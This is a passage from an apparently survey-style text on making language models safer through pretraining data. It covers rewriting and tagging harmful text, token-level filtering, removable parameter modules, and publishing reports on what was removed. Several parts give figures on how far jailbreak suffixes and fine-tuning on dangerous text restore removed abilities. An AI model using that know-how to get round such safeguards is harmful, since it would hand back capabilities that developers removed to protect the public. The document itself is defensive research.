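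Before the mathematics training, nearly all the models refused nearly all the harmful requests, so a developer who tested them only then would have seen no benefit from changing the pretraining data. Tags also had to be present early. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the tags first appeared after pretraining, compared with about 8% when they appeared throughout.

Rewriting can lose information. In one example from the paper, a page about a postcard showing three Black victims of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and a child. Its opening describes lynching as a painful part of American history, often connected to racism, but leaves out the town, the year and the number of victims. The rewriting model also replaces many people's voices with its own and may pass on its biases, as Trhlik and colleagues suspected theirs did.

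Still, rewriting may preserve more knowledge than removal. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens, varying when they added the rewritten pages and refusals to the safe text. The model trained with these additions from the start answered 12.7% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. Averaged over seven tests, their scores were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%.

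The best time to start adding the new material depended on how the model would be used. With ordinary sampling, the models were safest straight after pretraining if the new material began 20% or 60% of the way through, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, including the tagged material from the beginning was generally best, probably because the model had more time to connect the marker with harmful text. But SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20% or 60% when prompts ended with text automatically optimised to stop the model refusing.

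Starting earlier also means rewriting more text, so the experiment changed both the amount and the timing. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount. Amount is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but this result doesn't separate the two effects.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document can contain one dangerous paragraph among twenty harmless ones. In an experiment with medical text, Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with two alternatives. Token removal replaces the medical tokens with placeholders, while loss masking leaves them readable but doesn't train the model to predict them.

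Labelling single tokens is the hard part, since "virus" might refer to an infection or a computer program. The researchers began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They picked out 600 medical features and counted a token as medical if at least two of them were four standard deviations or more above their average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling a whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a smaller classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token.

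Token filtering did less damage to neighbouring knowledge than document filtering. The researchers tested both methods on models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of text removed between 3% and 50%. When both methods reduced the ability to predict medical text by the same amount, the models with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers.

At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the token-removal model's predictions of medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the document-filtered model's predictions with about 1/30. The methods differed less on two sets of medical exam questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on both, although the token-filtered models did worse on one set. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other subjects.

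Token removal was also the hardest method to undo. The researchers trained each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. The table compares how much text this took with how much was needed to undo RMU, a method meant to erase knowledge after pretraining.

| Method | Text needed to restore the ability, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
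| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Removal also made refusals easier to teach than document filtering did. Its main weakness is sensitivity to labeling errors. When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made removal much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold to remove more text, but this harms the model's other abilities, and only a large model with plenty of training can recover most of them.

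Token removal works better for medical text than for abusive text, which consists mostly of ordinary words. For abusive text, loss masking may be better than removal because the model can still learn from reading it. Wang and colleagues explain that the model has to understand an abusive passage to predict the harmless words that follow.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part of the model

All the methods so far rely on a classifier to find the suspect text. If it misses a document, the model learns from that document in the ordinary way. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method that can cope with some of these misses. It reserves a small set of parameters, $\theta_f$, for the unwanted subject and leaves the rest, $\theta_r$, for everything else. In simplified form, each training step changes them by

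$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\, a\, \nabla_{\theta_f} L, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r - \eta\, b\, \nabla_{\theta_r} L,$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on the text, the gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The switches $a$ and $b$ depend on the label.

| Label | $a$ | $b$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | 1 | 0 | Only the reserved part learns |
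| Certainly harmless | 0 | 1 | The reserved part is turned off, and the rest learns to work without it |
| Uncertain | 1 | 1 | Both parts learn |

After training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero, which deletes the reserved part.

The method can handle mislabelled text because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved part has learned the subject from labelled examples, it also responds to unlabelled text on that subject, so this text mostly changes the reserved part even though nothing confines the changes there. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients and found that text on the unwanted subject changed the reserved part much more than other text did, even with both switches on.

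Researchers tested absorption on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The leak shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

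A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. At any given level of general ability, the model with a deleted part knew less biology than models trained on filtered text, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method made training about 5–6% less efficient. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of biology text for both this method and the stricter filter, but only 13 million for RMU.

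In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled a related method up to 5 billion parameters. They added a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The developer can turn each module on or off, so one training run provides 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. With accurate labels, switching off modules closely matched filtering at every model size tested.

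With half the labels missing, the modules did much better. The researchers measured how much of a removed subject remained by finding the point in the ordinary model's training when it had the same loss. That point was 85% of the way through training for filtering and 60% for modules. The 60% figure is high partly because much of a model's ability to predict a virology paper comes from knowing English and scientific writing in general.

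The evidence on durability is weaker. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing subjects with only about half a million tokens each, whereas the tests in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million. They also didn't know whether post-training would spread the knowledge back into the rest of the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. It reports that dangerous knowledge didn't spread back this way during post-training, because the model kept sending the relevant tokens to the experts reserved for them. The developer then deletes those experts from the public version and keeps a full version for authorised users.

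A full version of the model would be useful to a vaccine laboratory, but a thief could steal it. A developer who filters the corpus and trains only one model has no full version to protect. Neither approach solves the problem of dual-purpose facts or information supplied in a prompt.

### Publishing an account of the removals

Anscombe thought that investigators who left out a true but unusual reading should report it. A count of the pages removed is probably enough for web pages that software has garbled. Readers need more detail about text that people wrote on purpose, including what kinds of writing the developer removed and how often the filter was wrong.

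Existing practice covers parts of this. Maini and colleagues propose a "data safety report card" for every published corpus. The card shows how a sample of the text is distributed across their harm scores, and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens. Because it describes only what is in the corpus, it can reveal harmful text that a filter missed but not harmless text that the filter removed. Marin publishes its processing code and a catalogue of its sources, with their licences and, where possible, exact versions. Held also reports how many tokens were removed as duplicates and how many as test answers. *Organize the Web* offers topic and format classifiers that a developer could run on the removed and surviving text.

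A fuller account of a corpus would contain the following.

| Contents | What readers could check |
|---|---|
| Sources, with dates and versions | What the developer started with |
| Every filter, with its threshold and its place in the sequence | Why a given document is missing |
| Amount removed by each filter, by topic, language and dialect | Whose writing the filters removed most |
| Error rates from a random sample of removed text that people have read | How much of the removed text was harmless |
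| Error rates from a random sample of surviving text | How much harmful text remains |
| Sampling rates, tags and rewritten text | How the developer changed the text that stayed |

The breakdown by dialect matters because a filter can remove little text overall but much of the text in one dialect. A global count of NASA's rejected ozone readings would similarly have hidden their concentration over Antarctica. Speakers of each dialect would need to check its figures because dialect classifiers are unreliable.

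Publishing all of the removed text would often be a mistake. A list of the papers that a weapons filter removed would be useful to someone who wanted to build a weapon, and text removed for privacy should stay private. Exact records can also conflict with authors' wishes. Marin downloads data from its original publishers instead of storing public copies, so that when an author withdraws a work, future versions of the corpus leave it out. After a withdrawal, however, nobody can reproduce the earlier version exactly. Developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing counts and error rates and letting outside auditors read samples of the removed text under supervision.
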